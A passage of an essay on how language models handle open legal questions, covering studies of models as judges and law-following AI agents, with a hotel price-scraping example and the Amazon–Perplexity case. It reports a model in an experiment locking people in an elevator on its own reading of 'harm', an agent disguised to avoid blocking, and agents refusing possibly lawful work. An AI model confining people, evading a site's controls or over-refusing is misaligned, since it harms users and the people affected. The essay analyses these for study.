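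In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Like the students' decisions, the model's depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, and the researchers call it a formalist judge. They rewrote their instructions several ways but could not make it decide more like a human judge.

The same pair's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) uses the car accident case. GPT-5 chose the outcome that they coded as legally correct every time, whether the law was a rule or a standard, while the human judges had done so 52 percent of the time. Posner discussed both experiments in an April 2026 lecture and, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, warned against treating the models' consistency as a reason to replace judges. He said that law students show the same rigidity and asked,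 "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also thinks that models learn the official story of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges.

These results show that a model will follow a legal text when the researchers' reading matches the text. They are weaker evidence about cases where accepted techniques support two answers, because the researchers had to treat one answer as right. For example, the American version of the war-crimes experiment used only the weak precedent for acquittal, in which the court had not needed the definition that helps the defendant to decide the case. A model that follows this precedent has read it loosely, while a judge who sets it aside may have read it strictly. Posner and Saran count only the loose reading as following precedent, although Llewellyn's list of techniques includes both.

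The car accident has a similar problem. The Restatement, the treatise from which the "most significant relationship" test comes, presumes that the law of the place of injury applies in personal injury cases unless another state has a stronger connection. A judge who applied that law under the standard may have relied on this presumption and found the drivers' shared home too weak a connection to displace it. Some of the 48 percent were surely mistakes, since the old rule leaves little room for disagreement. But under the standard, coding only one answer as correct will count some defensible readings as errors.

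The samples also differ because the 31 judges were different people with different careers, while a thousand answers from GPT-4o come from one trained model. Those answers resemble asking one judge the same question a thousand times. A high consistency score shows how steady that one reader is, but it is little evidence of whether other competent readers would agree.

### Deciding which differences matter

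Distinguishing a precedent takes two steps, finding a difference and showing that it matters. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both steps in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. They built their problems from factors in American trade secret law, of the same kind as those in the hotel example, and computed the right answers with a program that applies fixed definitions.

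Suppose the guest who lost her suitcase won partly because the hotel knew of earlier thefts, and a new guest sues a hotel that knew of none. This difference is a distinction because the first hotel's knowledge made the first guest's case stronger. The new hotel's lawyer will emphasize it to challenge the new guest's claim that the hotel had reason to expect a thief. But if the police had warned the hotel about thieves in the neighborhood, her lawyer can play the distinction down, since the warning gave the hotel the same reason to be careful. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant when a lawyer can emphasize it and the other side cannot play it down.

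Each model got 253 problems of each type. All the models found every distinction. When asked whether a particular distinction could be emphasized or played down, GPT-5 was right 92 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65 percent. When asked to list all the significant distinctions in a case, the reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) had success rates ranging from 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34 percent for the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning never succeeded.

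The scoring was strict, because one wrong entry made the whole list wrong. If a case has four distinctions, as in one example, a model that judged each correctly 92 percent of the time would get the whole list right only about 72 percent of the time (0.92⁴). The actual scores were less than half of that, so strict scoring does not explain the collapse. The models had trouble keeping track of all the parts at once. They also tended to reason longer on the problems they got wrong.

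All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to what models can do now. The design has a more lasting limit, which is that the researchers supplied the factors, said which side each one favored, and fixed how strongly it supported each legal concern. Realists thought lawyers disagree about exactly these matters. The experiment measures whether a model can carry out the logic of distinguishing after someone else has settled them.

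### The same appeal twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) comes closer to Llewellyn's question because it treats neither side of a case as correct. It starts with 500 US Courts of Appeals decisions in which the judges split two to one, so at least one experienced judge had taken each side.

The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into five paragraphs, three of facts and one for each side's best arguments, and change the names, because a language model has almost certainly seen the original opinions during training. They then asked three models each question 20 times in identical words, with every available setting chosen to make the answers repeat. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each party.

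| Model (late 2024 versions) | Questions with answers for both sides | Share of answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

They tested o1 on only 50 of the questions because of the cost, and it was unstable on 14.

A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found the legal analysis sound in every pair. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the competing arguments or interests. In one case about commercial speech, all three models sometimes found that a restriction went further than necessary and sometimes found that it did not. The standard was loose enough to support either answer.

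This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model can produce two orthodox answers to one dispute, which Llewellyn thought competent lawyers could do in any case that merited an appeal. But only one expert read the analyses, and finding an analysis sound is weaker than finding that a court could properly adopt it. The models also argued from a summary that o1 had written to make the two sides equally strong, rather than from the precedents themselves.

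Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cannot see inside commercial models, but they suggest that the answers vary because the same question may run on different machines, or because the order in which a computer adds long decimals may change. If they are right, a rounding difference determined which side won, which is troubling. They compare the models to Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Shull knew he was deciding by chance, but a model's opinion reads as if the arguments had decided the matter. A lawyer who sees only one of the 20 answers cannot tell that another run would have favored her client.

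Posner also used a coin in his lecture. In the closest cases, he would rather have a person toss it than a language model, "so we can argue about it". He seems to object less to chance than to having no person who must answer for the result.

Stable answers would not solve this problem. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to 447 of the questions, even though federal judges had disagreed about all of them. But its answers matched the courts' barely more often than a coin would. So its consistency came from something in the model, such as a habit of favoring one kind of argument, and not from the law, or at least not from the law as the majority saw it. Twenty identical answers also don't prove that a model would always choose the same side. One that chose the other side one time in a hundred would still give 20 matching answers about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).

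The three models agreed with one another between 70 and 79 percent of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted each question toward one side, or that similar training may have given the models similar leanings. If similar training is the cause, consulting a second model for an independent opinion would often be a mistake.

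### What tips a model toward one side

If the law leaves a choice open and a model still makes it the same way each time, researchers can ask what determines that choice. One answer is which model they use. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models for advice on a classic problem in contract law. A seller has promised goods for $100, and another buyer now offers $150. The first buyer could get the same goods elsewhere for $110, so the seller could break the promise, pay $10 in compensation, and come out $40 ahead. Some American lawyers see nothing wrong with this, because the law requires only that the first buyer be no worse off. Others think a contract is a promise to perform, and that paying damages does not excuse breaking it.

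According to their summary for Vanderbilt Law School, the experiment covered 158,388 decisions. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. On average, the models recommended breach about nine percentage points more often when the contract named the sum due for breach.

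Both models were highly predictable, but in opposite directions. They were advising a business, not reading a precedent, so the result does not show what either would do as a judge. But it shows that a firm picking a model may be picking a side in an old legal argument, probably without knowing it. A client choosing a human lawyer runs the same risk, although she can ask him what he thinks of broken promises, and his advice affects his reputation.

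The wording of the question can also affect a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) studied the ordinary meaning of words, the subject on which the justices in *Yates* divided. Federal appellate judge Kevin Newsom had consulted language models about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, reasoning that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. The researchers took 138 insurance disputes from an earlier survey of 1,338 Americans, such as whether a car's GPS device is an "accessory". They asked 14 openly available models and GPT-4 about each dispute in nine ways, for example by asking whether the customer was covered, whether he was not covered, or whether the model agreed that he was covered.

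Small changes of this kind could reverse a model's answer, and no model's answers correlated more than moderately with the survey's. The models are old, and the researchers limited them to one-word answers, which gave them no chance to reason. The finding still matters to anyone who uses a model as a dictionary, because two lawyers who each asked an honest question could get opposite definitions, and a dishonest lawyer could reword her question until she got the definition she wanted.

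Advocates are a third influence, and a more respectable one, since courts are supposed to listen to argument and Llewellyn counted adversary argument among his steadying factors. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis asked how much a model's decision depends on who argues the case. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and accepted that none had an uncontroversial right answer.

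Four models served as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. They wrote some from the facts alone and others with the real lawyers' arguments as well. Twenty set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, served as judges, and three of the four advocate models were among them. In each trial, a judge received the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates, and named a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won half its cases if only the merits mattered. Across 24,000 trials, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

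| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, average over all pairs | Strongest against weakest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60–61% | 73–75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60–61% | 68–72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69–70% | 90–91% |

The figures for the first three models come from their higher reasoning settings, and each range covers the two kinds of argument. The gap between advocates was usually widest when GPT-4o faced GPT-5.1. With DeepSeek judging, a party with the better advocate would win nine times out of ten, even though each advocate had argued both sides of the same disputes.

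A low figure may mean that the judge thought the case through, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and so chooses at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further trials to separate these possibilities and found evidence that some models were failing to recognize the better argument. A high figure is not always bad, because a judge ought to change her mind when an advocate finds a point that the other side missed.

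Nobody has put the same 1,200 arguments to human judges, so we can't settle how worrying this is. Llewellyn's remark about the broker and the agent suggests that human judges are persuadable too, but he was guessing about a single lost case, whereas the models' figures are measurements.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments identifies both which reading of a precedent a judge or model adopted and what led to it. Spamann and colleagues noted whether judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, but not whether they read it strictly or loosely. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found opposite answers that were both soundly reasoned, which shows that a choice took place, but they counted which party won, not how the result was reached. Suttle and Lillis varied the advocate and also recorded only the winner. *Judge AI* and *Silicon Formalism* measure obedience to what the researchers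 had decided in advance the law required.

Researchers have begun to build tests that leave some room for judgment. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of criminal cases, treats a good verdict as something between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion, and scores models against three references written by lawyers. This improves on a single answer key, but the score still depends on how close a verdict comes to those references, so a verdict that follows a fourth lawyer's equally orthodox view could lose points.

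A direct test could ask experienced lawyers to read a precedent and list the readings they would accept from a court, including ones they disliked. Judges or models would then decide a new case that comes out differently under different readings. Other lawyers, who did not know the purpose of the study, would identify the reading behind each decision. The researchers could also vary a detail that should not matter. In the case of the guest who fell asleep in the lobby, for example, some subjects could read that she was a wealthy tourist and others that she was a nurse coming off a night shift.

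Suppose the judges mostly held the hotel responsible when the guest was a nurse, reasoning that it could have prevented the theft cheaply, and mostly ruled against the tourist, reasoning that she could have watched her bag. Any lawyer would accept each opinion on its own, because both principles fit the earlier cases. The fault would appear only when someone compared the opinions. Testing for it in human judges would require a large sample of judges willing to take part, but a researcher could give the same language model both versions hundreds of times in an afternoon.

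## An AI agent told to follow the law when several readings are orthodox

The models in these experiments only had to name a winner. An AI agent also books flights, files forms or copies data for a person or company (its "principal" in legal terms), and it may break a law before anyone notices that the law was unclear.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such a "law-following AI" would serve its principal loyally but refuse illegal orders and illegal means. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary now that models can read laws in ordinary language with some reliability and search for the relevant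 statutes and cases. They expect future agents to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed a proposal to constrain AI agents by law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give four reasons for using law rather than moral principles. Democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than a company's list of values. Law comes from a small set of known sources. It is usually more precise than morality. When people disagree about what a law means, courts can settle the question.

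Llewellyn's argument weakens the point about precision, because even a small set of sources can support several readings. Courts can settle disputes, but usually only after someone has acted and someone else has sued. His argument does not affect the points about legitimacy and sources.

The workshop report also raises the question of whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who gives priority to a statute's words, or a purposivist, who gives priority to its aims. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretive method among the decisions designers must make, along with which country's law an agent should follow. But both schools are mainly theories about statutes, and neither settles whether an agent should read a precedent strictly or loosely.

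### Collecting prices from an unwilling website

Suppose a San Francisco company compares hotel prices. Its AI agent has a general instruction to follow the law, and each evening it collects room rates from the websites of forty hotel chains. One chain writes to tell the company to stop. That chain posts its ordinary rates on pages anyone can open and shows lower rates to members who log in. Several members have given the company their passwords so it can check those rates for them.

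The main federal law on the subject is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to combat hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information by doing so. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. The Act does not define authorization. Three decisions bear on whether the chain's letter withdraws authorization, two of them from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

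Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It sent promotional messages through Facebook to its users' friends, with the users' consent, and continued after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the court held Power liable in 2016 for the messages it caused after the letter.

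In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant was paid to search a license plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. It described the test as whether the gates to a computer, or to part of one, are up or down. It left open whether a contract or policy can lower a gate, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

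The third case concerned hiQ, a data analytics company that copied information from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and blocked it. hiQ won a preliminary order against the blocking, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2022. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court asked whether hiQ's conduct was like "breaking and entering". According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms That Data Scraping From Public Websites Does Not Violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the court reasoned that a computer hosting public pages has no gates to raise or lower. But Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* notes that the court ruled only that hiQ had "raised at least serious questions" about whether its conduct was lawful.

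A lawyer can read each of the three cases strictly or loosely.

| Precedent | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | A company may not keep sending promotions through its customers' Facebook accounts after Facebook objects | Anyone who keeps using a website after its owner objects has no authorization |
| *Van Buren* (2021) | An officer who may use a database does not violate the Act by using it for a bad reason | The Act forbids only going through a closed gate |
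| *hiQ* (2022) | hiQ had a good enough case to keep its access while the lawsuit continued | Nobody needs permission to read a page that anyone can open |

A judge may mix the two kinds of reading in one opinion, so all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations are available. For the chain's public rates, they work out like this:

- Three combinations permit the agent to collect. They read *Power Ventures* strictly and at least one of the other two cases loosely.
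- One forbids it. It reads *Power Ventures* loosely and the other two strictly.
- One settles nothing. It reads all three strictly, which leaves the agent with the bare word "authorization".
- Three make the precedents conflict, because they read *Power Ventures* loosely along with at least one of the others.

Counting the combinations does not show how strong each one is. A lawyer would probably resolve the conflicts in the company's favor, either because the Supreme Court outranks the Ninth Circuit or because Facebook accounts are behind passwords and the chain's public pages are not. The permissive answer is the better one for the public rates, since *hiQ* is the later case and much closer to the facts. But the other answer is defensible, because the court in *hiQ* left the question open for a later stage of the lawsuit.

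The member rates are a harder question because only members have access to them. The members shared their access with the company, and the chain's letter tried to revoke it. Power Ventures also had its users' consent and had received a letter telling it to stop. Until the summer of 2026, a cautious lawyer would have told the company to leave the member rates alone.

### A shopping agent on Amazon

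In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity decided not to reveal the Assistant in its user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser can use to identify itself to a website, so Amazon could not easily block it.

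Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* when she ruled for Amazon on March 9, 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorization, and barred it from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She had indicated in her tentative ruling that the question was close. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4. None of the three judges dissented.

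The judges decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, and that the user had done so with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* was an obstacle to this view, since Power could hardly have been liable for unauthorized access without any access. The judges answered that the 2016 court had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers, although they conceded that the court's description implied it. The strict doctrine supports their answer, because a court does not decide a point that it never considered, while the loose doctrine supports Amazon, because Power's liability depended on access.

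The judges read *Van Buren* more generously. They adopted its definition of access as entering a computer system, although nobody in *Van Buren* had disputed that the sergeant entered the database. Perplexity's servers communicate with the user's browser and never directly with Amazon's servers, so under that definition Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system. The judges also pointed out that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and that software is a tool, not a person. They cited a dictionary and a definition from the federal gun laws for the meaning of "whoever".

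They added the rule that doubt about a criminal law favors the defendant, and two arguments that Llewellyn would have recognized as situation sense. The first was that Amazon's reading might make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in, and the second was that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. They were willing to assume that Amazon's reading was reasonable, but thought it too far from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking.

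The Ninth Circuit then limited its decision in advance to access under this Act and a similar California one, on the evidence in this case. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether the answer would change if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

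The Amazon ruling helps the hotel price company less than it might expect. If the company's agent runs on the company's own servers and logs in with members' passwords, those servers contact the chain's servers directly, and *Power Ventures* still looks like the closer case. A loose reader would say that the members are accessing the site and the agent is their tool. If the company instead gave members a program that collected the rates inside their own browsers, the ruling would fit well. The company would get the same prices either way, so an agent that can choose its own method would have to notice that the law may depend on where the software runs.

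The ruling also shows that "follow the law" can mean two things. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool, so the Act imposes no duty on the software. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead obey the rules that would apply to it if it were human. A human assistant who logged in with a customer's password to do her shopping after being banned by Amazon would look rather like Power Ventures. So an agent that follows the law as it stands can shop, but one that obeys the rules for humans might have to refuse.

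### Who makes the choice

A model with no instructions about interpretation still has to interpret. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, where GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One of those laws forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After the model learned that a deadly virus was spreading and the government had ordered everyone to stay put, a couple insisted on going to the lobby. Although nobody had told it to read "harm" broadly, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later released them on the ground that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

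He and colleagues then measured how often models differ. They took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models and asked five openly available models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85 percent. Where a broad and a narrow reading of a rule gave opposite answers, the models leaned toward the broad one on average, though not for every rule.

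The rules in this test are much vaguer than most statutes, and the models are older and smaller than today's best, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would disagree over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researchers' next experiment is more useful. They took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, tested them on 5,000 conversations, and told the models to use one of twelve interpretive strategies, such as reading broadly or reading narrowly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five models agree. With yes-or-no answers, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. Naming a strategy usually lowered the average entropy, though some strategies did not help with some rules.

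Models therefore agree more when somebody tells them how to read cases, but that person has then made part of the choice. In the hotel example, if the company tells its agent to read every case narrowly, each of the three precedents applies only to its own facts, and none covers the public rates. If it tells the agent to read every case broadly, *Power Ventures* forbids what *hiQ* permits. To get a definite answer, the company has to specify which cases to read narrowly and which broadly, and in doing so it decides the question itself.

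Choosing textualism or purposivism does not avoid this. A textualist might say that a company has no "authorization", in the ordinary sense of the word, once the chain has refused it. A purposivist might say that reading public prices is nothing like hacking. Yet the judges in the Amazon case ruled for Perplexity partly on the text, citing the words "whoever" and "accesses".

He and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, rewriting a rule until different interpreters agreed about it. The company cannot rewrite the Act, but it can replace "follow the law" with "stop collecting from any site whose owner objects", which leaves its agent little to interpret. But because the company wrote that rule itself, it cannot claim for the rule the legitimacy that O'Keefe and colleagues value in law.

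Anthropic and OpenAI have recently moved the other way. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them, keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the constitution gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, reasoning that more capable models need judgment where instructions give no answer. Explanations may well guide an agent through cases that no rule anticipated, but readers who accept the same explanation can still apply it differently, as judges who agree on a statute's purpose often do.

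Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe what people lose when a model makes such a choice for them. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the usual ways people argue about meaning. They accept that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful, and that people and institutions do it constantly. Models differ partly in scale, since so many people send their questions to the same few systems. Readers also tend to take a polished answer as final, and they cannot appeal it as they could a court's.

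One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply in 2023 with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. A librarian might have hesitated over some of the books and asked a colleague. An agent may not even give its user an answer that they could question. The hotel company sees a table of prices, which doesn't show that the agent read *Power Ventures* strictly to get them.

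### What the agent cannot choose

The law still rules out a good deal. No accepted reading of the three cases would let the company's agent guess a member's password, because the Act was meant to stop that kind of break-in. The agent also could not dismiss *Power Ventures* because Facebook is a social network and a hotel chain is not. On the reason model, that difference does not distinguish the case, since the kind of business favors neither side.

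Training supplies a second constraint. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares judges with language models. A judge looks for patterns in past cases and extends them to the new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. "Past patterns constrain as much as they permit," Caputo writes of judges. He also compares theories of judging with training methods, for example Dworkin's search for the principles behind past decisions with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by criticizing and ranking responses according to written principles.

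A model could be bound without anyone giving it rules of interpretation. A model that has read thousands of opinions and briefs has learned which arguments lawyers accept, much as Llewellyn's judges learned them in practice. It will seldom propose a distinction that a court would find ridiculous. This limits the agent before it considers any particular case.

But unlike training data, precedents have ranks. One Supreme Court decision outweighs a hundred blog posts about it, and an overruled case has no authority however often people once cited it. A model learns from all of this material together, so it may reproduce the most common view instead of the authoritative one. Suppose a developer finished training the hotel company's model in June 2026. Its training data would include commentary on Judge Chesney's order but nothing on the appeal court's reversal in August. Unless the agent looks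 for newer cases, it will apply a reading that the appeal court has since rejected.

Caputo also recognizes that past cases sometimes support several rules equally well. A judge then chooses by considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle, he writes, and gives reasons that later judges can use. An agent can choose by the same considerations, but its reasons usually stay in a log file, so the next agent cannot learn from them and the hotel chain cannot dispute them.

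### Without opposing counsel or an appeal

Llewellyn traced the regularity of appellate decisions largely to the conditions under which judges work, and an agent has few of those conditions. When the hotel company's agent decides whether to collect the member rates, it has only the letter, and the chain is not there to argue. In the Amazon case, both companies had teams of lawyers, and seven outside groups or coalitions also had counsel. The judges took their clearest description of how the Assistant works from a brief filed by a coalition led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. Without the lawyers' help, the court might have misunderstood the facts on which its ruling depended.

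The agent's principal also wants a particular answer. Judges must be impartial, but the hotel company makes money from complete price lists, and it chooses the model and writes the instructions. Even an honest company will probably buy a model that collects the prices over one that keeps refusing, and so will its competitors.

Nobody publishes or reviews the agent's reasons, and the agent cannot appeal. According to the workshop report, several participants thought that giving agents legal duties without any rights would be unworkable, because deciding fairly whether an agent had broken the law might require something like a right to counsel or to an appeal.

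The agent has one advantage over an appellate court because it can change the facts, while the court has to accept the trial record. The agent can ask the chain whether it sells access to its rates, or leave the member rates out.

The greatest difference between an agent and a lawyer is that an agent can exist in many copies. If a thousand companies received letters like the hotel chain's and asked their own lawyers, some would stop and others would continue, and the rest would learn from the first few lawsuits whether continuing was legal. A thousand copies of one agent would probably all do the same thing. If they all continued and a court then ruled for the website owners, all of them would have broken the law. If they all stopped, nobody would sue, so the courts would never settle the question.

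### Four rules for selecting a reading

An obvious rule for a law-following agent is to predict what a court would decide and act on the prediction. The workshop report describes such predictions as one possible basis for judging whether an action is legal. An advantage is that people can check the predictions against later decisions. Under this rule, the agent would collect the public rates, because *hiQ* makes a ruling against the company unlikely.

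For a shopping agent like Comet's, the rule's answer depends on the date and the court. By April 2026 a trial judge had ruled against Perplexity and the appeals court had suspended her order, so the best prediction differed between the two courts. The agent would also need a threshold for how much risk of illegality to accept. A 30 percent chance may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a dispute over hotel prices, but not when somebody might go to prison.

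Prediction is also least reliable where the choice is most open. The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test did about as well as chance on split appeals. Newer models may do better, but a case that divided experienced judges will always be hard to predict. The agent must also predict how a court would rule if someone sued, not whether anyone is likely to sue. Otherwise the rule would allow any violation that victims are too poor or too busy to challenge.

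Under another rule, the agent would take whichever orthodox reading is least favorable to its principal. This rule is simple and corrects for the principal's interest. The company's agent would collect neither the public rates nor the member rates.

It would also let any website owner bind the agent by sending a letter. A chain could hide its prices from comparison sites by objecting, even though *hiQ* suggests that it has no right to hide them. And Perplexity would have withdrawn the Assistant from Amazon after the first warning, so the Ninth Circuit would never have ruled that the shopping was probably legal. The workshop report warns that agents that refuse too much frustrate their users without making anyone safer.

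The rule gives odd results when both sides have agents. Suppose the hotel chain's agent is deciding whether to block the price company. Because hiQ won an order against LinkedIn's blocking, the least favorable reading for the chain is that blocking is illegal. So the chain's agent doesn't block, the company's agent stops collecting, and each gives up something the law may allow.

The rule makes more sense for the government agents that most concern O'Keefe and colleagues. If an official orders an agent to freeze protesters' bank accounts under a statute that might permit it, a mistaken refusal delays the freeze, and someone can ask a court to approve the order. A mistaken freeze could leave people unable to pay their rent while they wait for a hearing. A later lawsuit is a weak remedy because immunity rules often protect officials from paying for such mistakes.

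A third approach is to disclose the alternatives. Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), propose that a legal AI system should give a definite answer where the law supports one, set out the competing obligations where the law is contested, or state that it may have missed something. They distinguish gaps in a model's information, which more data can fill, from conflicts in the law itself, which human legal actors should resolve.

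Their example is a research group that collects marine organisms from a country's waters and from the high seas, using an Indigenous community's knowledge. Three overlapping treaties cover such projects. One of them clearly requires the parties to give notice before collection, so the system can state that requirement as settled. The treaties do not settle how the duty to share benefits with the community applies on the high seas, so the system should present both sets of provisions and mark the question as contested.

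Disclosure works only if the system finds the alternatives. Nanda and colleagues report that the best of four models, asked 15 questions about 377 treaty provisions, returned relevant provisions 77 percent of the time but found only 53 percent of those that applied. A list missing nearly half the relevant provisions could mislead a reader more than a single answer would, because it looks complete, so they want the system to warn users that it may have missed something.

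Disclosure also doesn't settle what an agent should do while it waits, and its value depends on who receives it. If the agent explains the strict and loose readings only to the hotel company, the company will be tempted to choose the reading it likes, and the chain will learn nothing. Disclosure to the chain would be more valuable. If the agent identified itself with a user-agent string, as Amazon wanted the Assistant to do, the chain could block it. If it did, the chain would have lowered a gate, in the terms of *Van Buren*, and the agent would have a much clearer answer than it got from the letter. The company would like this less, since it might lose the data.

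The last option is to ask a human. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification from its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents to consult lawyers in some situations, but they note that doing so for every legal question would make agents much less efficient. The hotel company's agent visits forty sites an evening and has received one letter, so asking a lawyer one question would slow it down very little.

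The agent has to recognize when it has a question for a lawyer. Running the model several times and consulting a lawyer if the answers differ is an unreliable test. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can give the same answer every time to a question that divided federal judges. A better trigger for consulting a lawyer is an outside event, such as a letter from a website owner or a court ruling on similar facts, because the agent can detect it without judging how open the law is.

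It also matters whom the agent asks. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it objected, and the company went ahead. If the Assistant had asked Perplexity, the company would almost certainly have told it to continue. The appeal court later came close to agreeing, but Perplexity had a stake in the answer. If the agent asks its principal, a person makes the decision and can answer for it in court. For a less partial opinion, the company would have to ask an outside lawyer or a judge. hiQ took its dispute to court after LinkedIn's letter. It sued in 2017, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in April 2022 that hiQ's access raised serious questions.
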